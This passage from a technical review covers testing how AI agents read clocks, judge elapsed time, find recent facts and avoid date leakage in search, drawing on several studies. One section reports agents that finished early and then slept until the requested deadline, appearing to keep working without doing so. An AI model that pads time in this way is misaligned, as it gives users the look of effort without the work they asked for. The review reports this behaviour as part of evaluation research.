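The two models in the top rows nearly always checked the date and then usually gave advice for an appointment that was over. Their reasoning shows that they had read the clock correctly. Across three of the conditions, Su and colleagues found 120 replies that included visible reasoning and wrongly treated the appointment as upcoming. In 116 of them, the model had already stated in its reasoning that the date had passed.

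They also compared ways of supplying the date, using matched pairs of replies:

| What the harness added | Wrong replies without it | Wrong replies with it |
|---|---|---|
| The current date, in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A finished clock call with its result | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A note with both dates, saying whether the appointment had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

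Giving the date as text helped about as much as giving it as a clock reading. Only the note that also included the comparison removed the error, so a date line alone would not have fixed these agents. This agrees with van Adrichem and colleagues, who found that a year in the prompt changes the year a model states far more than it changes the model's verb tenses.

The study's conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and a language model judged the advice, although a second one agreed with it on 366 of 379 replies. Because the tool was called Clock, the high rates of checking do not show that the same models would run `date` in a shell. The prompt and the clock never disagreed, so the study cannot show which one a model would follow.

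There is less evidence about which sources agents trust. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all accepted a time that a tool returned.

### Stating the date or pointing to the clock

A developer who wants an agent to get the date right can state it in the prompt or tell the agent to run `date`. Stating it takes little effort and works for a model with no tools, but the stated date can become outdated. Running the command takes an extra step but returns the current date each time, provided the machine's clock is right.

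Stating the date in the prompt also makes an agent less likely to check the clock. In Su and colleagues' study, the four models with visible reasoning called the clock in 93.5% of replies when the prompt gave no date and in 17.9% when it did. Skipping the call is sensible when the stated date is current, but an agent that keeps skipping it will miss the date change if the conversation continues for days.

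Neither method tests whether the agent would check the clock on its own, but telling it to run `date` still tests whether it can read the clock and use the result.

A developer can combine the two methods with a line such as "This conversation began on 21 February 2031. The command `date` prints the current time." Unlike "Today is 21 February 2031", this line stays true however long the conversation lasts.

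The two lines are also useful for testing a conflict between the prompt and the clock, because the right answer is clear. The tester sets the clock to 14 March 2031, tells the agent that the user has just returned to an old conversation, and asks it to book a table for next Friday. The correct date is 21 March. An agent that books 28 February has treated the old date in the prompt as today's. If it makes this mistake with "Today is" but not with "This conversation began on", the wording of the date line is a large part of the cause.

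## Elapsed time: testing whether a model notices how long has passed

An agent needs two clock readings or timestamps to tell how long it has been working. The sandbox clock can be set to any date, and it can skip idle time if the tester scores answers against simulated time. However, an unplanned clock change between the two readings makes the measured duration wrong. For example, if a synchronisation service moves the clock back by an hour during a 20-minute job, the job appears to have finished 40 minutes before it started. The tester should therefore measure the true duration with a separate timer outside the sandbox.

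People ask agents to do at least three things that depend on elapsed time:

- decide whether something they looked up earlier is still current
- say how long a finished job took
- work for a requested time.

An agent may subtract two times correctly and still misjudge whether a three-hour-old hotel price is out of date. It may also stop working early even though it can correctly report that it has 20 minutes left. A test should therefore separately measure whether the agent can calculate elapsed time, recognize outdated information, and use its remaining time.

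### Deciding whether earlier information is still current

Suppose an agent looked up a fact at time r, the clock now shows c, and information of that kind usually stays current for a period f. The agent should look again if

c − r > f.

The value of f may be a few seconds for a share price, but it is many years for the location of an airport. The agent can get r from a timestamp and c from the clock, but it has to estimate f from general knowledge.

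Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this decision in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, using a dataset called TicToc. (A different Cheng led *Dated Data*.) TicToc has 76 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to answer a user. In 29 of them, the information changes slowly or not at all (airport codes, for example). In 25 it changes occasionally (hotel rates), and in 22 it can change within seconds or minutes (share prices).

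GPT-4o wrote the conversations from handwritten examples, and 1,864 remained after another model and the researchers had removed the poor ones. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again. The researchers made three versions of each, which differ only in the time that passes before this last question. These are the average gaps:

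| How quickly the information changes | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or never | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Within seconds or minutes | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people scored each of the resulting 5,592 cases from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call a tool), using 1 or 2 if they were unsure but leaned one way. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with an average score below 0.5, meaning people wanted a direct answer, or above 2.5, meaning they wanted a new call. The paper's main text has these two thresholds the wrong way round, but its appendix on training uses the scale correctly. By the paper's count, people wanted a new call in 1,112 of the cases kept and a direct answer in 1,904.

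The selection leaves out 46% of the cases, including all those where people were unsure on average, so the scores measure how models handle clear cases.

### Scoring decisions to look again

TicToc's main measure is the *normalized alignment rate* (NAR), which averages a model's success in the two groups of cases:

NAR = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Here TP is the number of cases where people wanted a new call and the model made one, and FN is the number where they wanted one and it didn't. TN is the number of cases where people wanted a direct answer and the model made no call, and FP is the number where they wanted a direct answer but it made a call.

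Suppose people want a new tool call in 100 cases and a direct answer in 200. If a model calls the tool in 70 of the 100 and answers directly in 100 of the 200, its NAR is ½ × (70/100 + 100/200), or 60%.

A model that never calls a tool scores 50%, as does one that always calls a tool. Simple accuracy would be misleading because a model that never called a tool would agree with people in 63% of TicToc's cases.

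Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so a model can only guess from the topic. Most models scored close to 50% in this condition, and the best scored just above 55%. With a timestamp at the start of every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

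Models might struggle partly because they have to subtract one timestamp from another. To test this, the researchers also wrote the elapsed time into the messages, for example "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points, so subtraction is not the main problem.

Timestamps led most models to call tools more often in both groups of cases, including the group where people wanted a direct answer. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among cases with similar time gaps. The models may have been using the number of messages as a sign of how old the information was.

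Six Qwen3 models seldom appeared to consider time in their reasoning. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time. A model can use information without mentioning it, but reasoning before answering also improved these models' NAR little or not at all.

A message such as "2 minutes passed" leaves the model to decide whether the information is too old. The note that worked in Su and colleagues' appointment study also included the conclusion, which suggests that a harness should include one where possible, such as "this price has expired".

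The NAR gives equal weight to a missed call and a needless one, but they usually do different amounts of harm. A missed call can produce an outdated answer, while a needless call to a weather service wastes a second or two. But some of TicToc's tools make bookings, and repeating a successful call could book the same thing twice. A tester should report the two error rates separately as well as the average.

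### Reminders and training

Cheng and colleagues tried to improve the decisions by changing the system prompt. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt gave examples, such as that wet soil will still be wet five minutes after a reading but should be checked again after four days. The longer prompt helped the OpenAI reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but made little difference to most others.

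Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) worked better. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely than the other. The researchers trained five open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the remaining 26. All five improved greatly. Because the test scenarios were new, the models had learned something more general than which tools to call again, although the conversations were of the same kind as in training.

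In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of supplying elapsed time to a trained model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to choose actions that depend on elapsed time, such as whether to refresh stored data or wait for a background job. With no information about elapsed time, it chose correctly in 55% of cases. Adding the elapsed seconds directly to the model's internal values raised this to 93%. Training it with timestamps as ordinary text in the prompt worked better, at least for this model, and raised it to 99%.

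They also checked that the model was using the hidden number of seconds by shuffling these numbers between cases. Accuracy fell to 33%, and the wrong answers tended to be those that would have been right for the shuffled times. Testers can use the same check with timestamps, because a model that relies on them should answer according to a false one. For simple rules, such as refreshing data after an hour, Siavoshian and colleagues consider ordinary code more reliable than a language model.

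### Adding a clock to the test

TicToc puts both timestamps in the model's input, so an agent can pass without looking anything up. To test whether the agent reads the clock, the tester can timestamp only the earlier result.

The second lookup also has to take noticeable time or effort. If checking a queue takes one command, a sensible agent will check the queue again instead of running `date` to decide whether to. For example, a warehouse could have two scripts that take 20 minutes each, one to count the boxes and one to measure the floor area. The agent runs both, and each result includes the time. The tester then pauses the conversation, moves the sandbox clock forward, and has the user ask for one of the figures.

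| Information | Three minutes later | Three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | Use the earlier result | Count again |
| Floor area | Use the earlier result | Use the earlier result |

The harness should add no timestamps to messages, and the prompt should have no date line, because it could be wrong after the jump. The agent's input is then the same in both columns until it reads the clock or finds a newer timestamp. An agent that always recounts the boxes gets the three-day case right without noticing the gap, so the evidence of noticing is a difference in behavior between the columns. The tester should make the number of boxes differ between the two dates, so that the final answer shows which count the agent used.

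Information can also become outdated while a model is computing its reply. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) found that a screen-operating agent always hit a balloon when the screen paused until it clicked. When the balloon kept moving, the agent always missed, even though its click arrived before the deadline.

### Estimating how long a finished job took

An agent with timestamps can calculate how long a job took by subtracting the start time from the finish time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models without timestamps. They did short tasks, such as writing a story or fixing a bug, and were then asked how long each had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19.

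A small open model, OLMo3-7B, estimated 30 seconds for tasks that took 27. Garikaparthi considers this a coincidence because the model's estimates did not rise and fall with the true times. A model that always answers "30 seconds" will look accurate on tasks that take about 30 seconds, so a tester should include tasks of very different lengths. GPT-4o also did four jobs of about ten minutes each, using a command line and other tools, and afterwards estimated that each had taken about half a minute or less.

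Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found much better estimates from newer agents whose input did contain times. They tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the coding harness Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the harness Codex. AgentTime has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including programming, office work and science questions. For the look-back test, the researchers took each agent's finished runs on 23 of the tasks and asked how many minutes each run had taken. They asked twice in each of five conditions:

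| Condition | What the model has in its input | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session | The usual tools and one that reports elapsed time |
| Native | The finished session | The usual tools |
| Context-only | The finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log | None |
| Scrubbed | The same transcript without timestamps, other time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning | None |

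If a run took time T and the model estimated E, its error is the larger of E/T and T/E. Estimates of 5 and 20 minutes for a 10-minute run are therefore both off by a factor of 2. The researchers took the geometric mean of these factors, so a perfect model scores 1.

With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. They changed little between the native, context-only and replay conditions, but were much worse in the scrubbed condition. Sol's typical miss rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. Fable's and Astra's both rose to about 2.6, which was 1.9 times Fable's earlier figure and 2.5 times Astra's.

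This pattern suggests that the models were reading the times in their transcripts. In the replay condition, a new session read about the job without having spent any time on it. If accuracy depended on an internal sense of time built up while working, it should have fallen in this condition, but it stayed about the same. The transcripts contained plenty of written times, such as durations in test reports and dates in file listings, and many agents searched for them.

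But the replay and scrubbed conditions differed in more than the written times. The scrubbed transcripts also lacked the model's encrypted reasoning, which could have helped it judge how much work it had done. The largest errors came from ten questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An agent probably spends most of its time on such a question reasoning, so without the reasoning the transcript contains little except the question and a short answer. On the other 13 tasks, the typical miss in the scrubbed condition was 1.7 for Sol, 2.0 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra, though the exact figures are uncertain with so few tasks. A tester could separate the two causes with an open model, by removing the written times and keeping the reasoning.

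Even a transcript with no times gives some information about duration, because longer jobs usually produce more text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a simpler test of this, in which models judged which of two conversations had taken longer. The models associated more text with more time. In an early study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of events in a transcript tracked the true duration slightly better than the agents' own estimates did. The correlation with true duration was 0.91 for event count and 0.86 for the agents' estimates in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex. A tester should therefore compare a model's estimates with a simple prediction from transcript length before concluding that it keeps track of time.

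The scrubbed condition also shows why a test should let a model decline to answer. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, and Fable gave none in 8, while Sol always gave one. The researchers then asked again for a best estimate and included those answers in the averages. Declining is reasonable when the input contains no times, so a tester should record the first reply separately from the estimate given when asked again.

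### Working for a requested time

A user may ask an agent to keep improving a program for an hour. The agent then has to note the starting time, check the clock as it works and find something useful to do until the hour is over.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added a request of this kind to each of their 222 tasks. Each agent did each task three times, with a different requested duration each time. The longest duration was typically 16 times the shortest, as in 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and a few were longer than a day. The agents could read the time in their containers. For questions that came with no other tools, the researchers supplied a clock tool. A timer outside the container ran from when the agent received the task until its session ended, so the agent could neither see nor change the recorded time.

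| Agent | Ended within 5% of the request | Ended earlier | Ended later | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. It ran past the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times. Fable adjusted its working time more on open-ended tasks, where it could always make further improvements. On one programming problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

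The difference comes mainly from the models rather than the harnesses. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, each model behaved much as it had in its usual harness.

An agent may stop when it finishes a task even if it has tracked exactly how many minutes remain, so Fable's low score does not show that it can't tell the time. In other runs, however, it plainly lost track of the time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It wrote that it was checking to pace itself against the requested 1.25 minutes, and it answered 15 minutes after the start. It read the clock twice, but the first reading came too late to help. A harness could reduce this problem by putting the starting time in the prompt.

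An agent can also finish on time without working for the whole period. The researchers read transcripts of on-time runs, leaving out the closed-book questions, and sorted them by what the agent did near the end. Of 49 such Astra runs, 11 were still changing the result or waiting for a necessary job, 24 were checking earlier work again, and 14 had apparently finished the task and then run a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. All four of Fable's on-time runs were still working. (These counts are small, especially for Fable.)

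A run that sleeps until the deadline passes as a test of timekeeping but fails as a test of whether the agent followed the request to keep working. More time often had little effect on quality. Each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest on nearly two-thirds of the tasks, and improved on about a quarter. A tester who wants to see an agent use its time should choose tasks with room for improvement and record when the result last changed.

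The 5% limit is strict for short requests, because an agent asked for 75 seconds has to finish within 3.75 seconds of the target and a slow connection can make it late. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's question runs through another provider, the number on time fell from 12 to 7, although its typical miss rose only from 1.06 to 1.09. Reporting the typical miss as well as the on-time share makes such small delays easier to recognise. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, with one wording, so results for individual tasks are less reliable than the totals.

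### Predicting how long a job will take

An agent cannot find out how long its next job will take by checking a clock. A wrong prediction is therefore not a failure to look up the time, and a tester should treat prediction tasks separately from the tasks above.

Before each of his 68 tasks, Garikaparthi asked each model how many seconds it would need. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. Both gave somewhat longer estimates for tasks that took longer. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated the time, and their estimates had no significant relation to the true times.

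A model might be unable to predict a duration in seconds but still know which of two tasks will take longer. To test this, Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labeled harder was faster. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of them, which would happen about 3% of the time by chance. He concludes that it was judging by difficulty. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the other three models scored close to 50% and several pairs had nearly equal times, such as 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

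Estimates can also become more accurate simply because the tasks take longer. GPT-5's typical overestimate fell from 7.8 times at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at its highest. The tasks took longer at the highest setting, which brought the true times closer to estimates that were already too long. Testers should keep the reasoning setting and the provider the same when comparing predictions.

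Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found smaller errors with newer agents and longer jobs. They asked agents to forecast how long a task would take in one session and ran the task in another, without requesting a duration. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too long. Astra was therefore much better at working for a requested time than at predicting how long it would need.

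In an earlier comparison, Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer when asked about a skilled human professional's time instead of its own. A forecast question should therefore specify whose time to estimate.

Telling a model about its past errors may help a little. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far it had overestimated one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. But the tasks before and after the feedback were different, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four. For scheduling, he recommends logging how long each type of task has taken and using those times, with a timeout in the harness in case a job runs too long.

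## Recent events: testing whether a model looks them up

In October 2026, a model whose training data ends in January 2026 might describe the February 2026 Winter Olympics as upcoming. It could check the clock to learn that the Games are over, but it would need a separate search to find out who won. To answer most questions about recent events, a model has to look up both the date and the event, then use what it found.

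An outdated answer can come from a failure at any of these steps:

- Calling a past event upcoming. In the Olympics example, the model didn't get the current date.
- Naming a former office-holder as current. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026. They asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. It had the date and searched, but it didn't read enough of what it found.
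- Searching with an old year. The Cursor agent that put "2024" in a search query in October 2025 used its default date when it wrote the query.
- Rejecting a true report. Gemini 3 had articles from 2025 in its input and dismissed them as fakes, so it failed to accept the evidence.

To tell these errors apart, the harness should save every search query, every result, and every page or file that the agent opens.

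### Putting the answer in the sandbox

Live web search makes a test hard to repeat because the results change from day to day, and it can't supply news from 2031. A tester can instead put dated documents in a folder, or behind a small search tool, and ask what is true "now". The fact in question should have changed after the model's training cutoff, so that a model answering from memory gives a plausible but outdated answer.

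PayPal's CEO would work as a test question for a model with a cutoff in January 2026. The folder could hold a company profile from 2025 that names Chriss and a news report from March 2026 that names Lores, with the clock set to a later date. The folder should also cover a *control fact*, one that hasn't changed since the cutoff, such as a CEO who is still in the job. Without it, a model that assumes every office-holder has left would look well informed.

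An agent can pass this test without reading the clock, by trusting whichever document is newest. The tester can make the answer depend on the clock by including a notice of a future change. Suppose the 2031 sandbox contains this notice, dated 3 February 2031: "Dana Reyes will replace Tom Ito as head of the Leeds office on 10 March. The York office, led by Mina Shah, will move to Station Road on the same day." The tester runs each question at two clock settings without changing the documents.

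| Question | Clock at 3 March 2031 | Clock at 14 March 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Who heads the Leeds office now? | Tom Ito | Dana Reyes |
| Who heads the York office now? (control) | Mina Shah | Mina Shah |

An agent that assumes it is January 2026, or that takes the files' modification date of 20 February 2031 for today, will name Ito both times. An agent that always picks the newest name will say Reyes both times. Getting both Leeds answers right is therefore good evidence that the agent used the clock. The York question helps detect an agent that assumes everything changes, since such an agent may say that Shah has probably left.

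The model has no memory of the invented people in the office questions, so only the PayPal question can test whether it relies on new evidence over an old belief. A complete test needs both kinds of question.

### Current benchmarks of changing facts

RealTime QA in 2023 and FreshQA in 2024 were early benchmarks of questions whose answers change. Such questions need regular maintenance. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, assembled 144 questions from FreshQA and two newer datasets and checked the reference answers behind apparent failures. In 76% of the cases where the reference answer was at fault, the true answer had changed since the reference was written, so a model that looked up the current answer would have been marked wrong.

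A test must also ensure that the models don't already know the answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that this is hard to guarantee when models have different training cutoffs, and its search benchmark uses obscure and multi-step questions instead. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds its questions from successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and reports a marked drop in accuracy on facts newer than a model's training data.

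Walters and colleagues kept only facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff that any of their models reported. This gave them 225 facts about subjects such as drug labels, company revenues, deaths and sports transfers, plus about 120 control facts. The sports controls were players who had been at the same club since at least March 2024, matched to the transferred players by league level, time at the club and fame.

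The researchers asked models open questions ("Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?") and had them check claims. Each claim came in two versions, one with the old value and one with the current value, so a model that accepted or rejected everything would get only half right. Without search, the models judged 46% to 58% of claims correctly, close to guessing. With search, they judged 77% to 98% correctly.

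The table gives results for open questions with search. Except in the top row, every model used the researchers' own search tool, which returned the same ten saved results for a given fact. The last column covers all question types in the study.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs with search that opened no page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's web search | 93.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% |
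| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 76.0% |

The percentages of correct answers leave out abstentions, so they overstate how often a model that frequently declines answers correctly. Luna's two rows show that it stopped at the search results about five times as often with OpenAI's search tool as with the researchers' tool. A tester who replaces a product's search tool with a local one may therefore get results that don't apply to the product.

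Answers that relied only on the short extracts in the search results were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This comparison pools all the models, and some of the gap may come from weaker models opening fewer pages. Gemma opened pages far less often than gpt-oss-120b but was about as accurate.

A separate experiment is stronger evidence that reading a page matters. Walters and colleagues gave three models 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. With the search tool, Gemma accepted 14 of the 50 and opened no page for any of those 14. When the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt, Gemma accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

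The researchers examined Qwen3-8B's internal values to see how a model can have the right page and still give the old answer. A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word ranks highest at each layer. When the model gave the old answer, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the later layers but fell below it in the final ones. The prompts in this experiment stated the old club as something the model knew, so the old answer could have come from the prompt rather than from memory.

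Every prompt in the study gave the date, so these results show whether models look up facts, not whether they look up the date. Most prompts also asked for a fixed answer line, which usually allowed "cannot verify" as an answer. In a check without search, adding this request lowered Luna's rate of accepting false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Ordinary users don't add such a request, so Luna may make more of these errors in everyday use.

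### Good search results, wrong answers

The questions that Hu and colleagues chose are harder, and many require several steps of reasoning. Their models are no longer their developers' newest.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

To find out why the models failed, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search results contained the necessary evidence. If the evidence was missing, they used a language model to classify the cause as either a bad query (one with the wrong year, for example) or a failure of the search engine. They then ran the tested model again with only the correct evidence. If it succeeded, they added the other documents back to see whether these had misled it. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most common problem was that other documents misled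 them.

Outdated documents lowered accuracy less than recent ones that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with only the correct evidence, 64.6% with outdated documents added, and 55.6% with a mixture of both kinds added. In two earlier datasets, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by choosing the newest. A folder for a clock test should therefore include at least one recent document that is on the same topic but doesn't answer the question.

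*Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, an informal comparison published by Tom's Guide in September 2026, also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could give out-of-date answers even though they can search the web. It used only a few questions, so it can't show how often this happens or which chatbot is best.

### Date-controlled search tools

A tester can also vary how recent the search results are. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines a *date-controlled tool* as one with an adjustable latest date that affects what it returns. A search tool with the latest date t covers everything up to t, or only the period from s to t if it also has an earliest date s.

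Their agents had to fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers from a collection of well-known scientific breakthroughs published between 2000 and 2024. The agents could use Google searches with a date limit. The researchers hid 50% or 75% of the words and set the date limit before or after the paper's publication. They scored each completed abstract by its similarity in meaning to the original, with 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the range of scores across three date limits when half the words were hidden. Abstracts with the gaps left unfilled scored 0.66.

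| Model | Papers from 2003 | Papers from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68–0.76 | 0.66–0.78 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91–0.94 | 0.91–0.93 |

The date limit affected the weakest model most. The stronger models had probably been trained on these famous papers, so they could fill gaps from memory when a search found nothing. For a paper on the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, one agent's search returned nothing useful from before 2008, so the agent reasoned that the discovery was not yet known and completed the text from memory.

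In another experiment, the agents could choose between search tools that each covered a single year. Telling them to reason step by step about which tool to use raised GPT-4-turbo's score on the 2015 papers from 0.78 to 0.86, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.79 to 0.61. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

The agents tended to reset the date limit themselves, so the researchers had to add an instruction forbidding it. It is safer to keep the limit out of the agent's control, as FutureSim does with its news archive.

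### Search results from after the date limit

A date limit that the agent can't change may still let later information through, as the FutureSim researchers found with Brave. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo with 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They set each filter to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question.

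| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of the outcome, or the outcome itself | 71% | 81% |
| The outcome itself | 41% | 55% |

An agent that opened three pages instead of 100 would see such evidence less often. About a third of the individual pages contained information from after the limit, though much of it was irrelevant to the question. A language model scored the pages, and its scores exactly matched human reviewers' scores on 76% of a sample.

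Some pages had changed since their listed date. Others showed an old article beside current headlines, such as a 2016 article next to a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023. Some dates were wrong, as on a page "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The absence of an event can also be a clue. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war before 2024, a reader can conclude that there was none.

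These leaks make a model look better at forecasting than it is. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong clues.

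A date filter alone would pass a Yahoo Finance page of share prices, because the page's listed date is old even though its table keeps growing. Some researchers add another check after the filter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a check for pages updated after the date limit. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), a language model given the correct answer screens each search result for signs of it. A saved archive like FutureSim's is a simpler safeguard.

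### Later knowledge in the model's memory

Removing later information from the search results leaves it in the model. Suppose a tester sets the sandbox clock to 14 March 2022 and asks who the US president is now. The correct answer is Joe Biden. If the agent answers Donald Trump, it may have ignored the clock, or it may have read the clock and still used information about later years from its training. This use of later information is called *temporal leakage*. A tester who missed it could wrongly conclude that the agent never checked the date.

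Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether an instruction to assume an earlier cutoff prevents leakage. They gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o three kinds of question:

| Type of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that later changed | Who is president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Words that later gained a new meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
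| Events that a later event affected | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

In the last example, the right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody knew in 2018 that the pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The models usually failed on questions like this, where a later event affects the answer but isn't mentioned in the question. Two reasoning models did better, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%.

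The exact figures depend on the choice and format of the questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, reused the same question sets but kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. With the same kind of plain instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of the questions about affected events, compared with the 14% to 20% that Gao and colleagues had measured. On a stricter measure that required the correct answer for the assumed date, GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time. This rose to 66% when the model first had to state its assumed cutoff and recall some relevant facts with their years.

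The gap between the assumed date and the event matters too. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, asked models to assume a date shortly before an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, and then asked exactly when the event happened. They counted only events that the model could date correctly without this restriction, so any correct date was a leak. These are the leakage rates when the prompt also told the model not to use later information:

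| Model | Event one week later | One month later | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

The questions partly encourage leakage, because asking when a ship "ran aground" implies that the accident has happened, even though the model is supposed to assume an earlier date. (One of the paper's examples mistakenly uses a date after the accident. It asks about the Costa Concordia as of 28 January 2012, but the ship ran aground on 13 January.) Asai and colleagues avoided the leading wording by asking whether an event had ever occurred. With a plain instruction, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered no in 67% of cases when the assumed cutoff was the year of the event, and in 75% when it was nine years earlier.

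These studies all put the assumed date in the prompt rather than on a sandbox clock, and usually explained what the model should do. An agent that finds an old date on a clock has less reason to set aside what it knows about later events.

A model can also answer correctly from memory, without a lookup. If the sandbox documents say that Biden is president in 2022, an agent can name him without opening them. Setting the clock to a date after the training cutoff avoids both problems. If a test has to use a past date, the documents should contain facts that the model can't know, such as the heads of an invented company's offices. The tester should also ask the agent for the date in a separate run, to see whether it accepts the clock.

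## Software versions: reading what is installed

The installed version of a library also depends on the machine. A project might have version 1.26.4 of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, while the newest release is 2.5.4, according to Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*. A model that doesn't look up the version may choose neither. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write code and note the version of each library they used. For NumPy, 43% of the version numbers were 1.24.3.

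The *remembered version* is the one a model names, or writes code for, without looking anything up. Like a default date, it tends to lag behind the end of the training data. Commands can show the installed version and the newest release, but not the remembered version, so the tester has to measure that in a baseline without tools. The JavaScript examples use lodash, a library of helper functions.

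| | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Installed version | `python3 -m pip show numpy` | `npm ls lodash` |
| Newest release | `python3 -m pip index versions numpy` | `npm view lodash version` |

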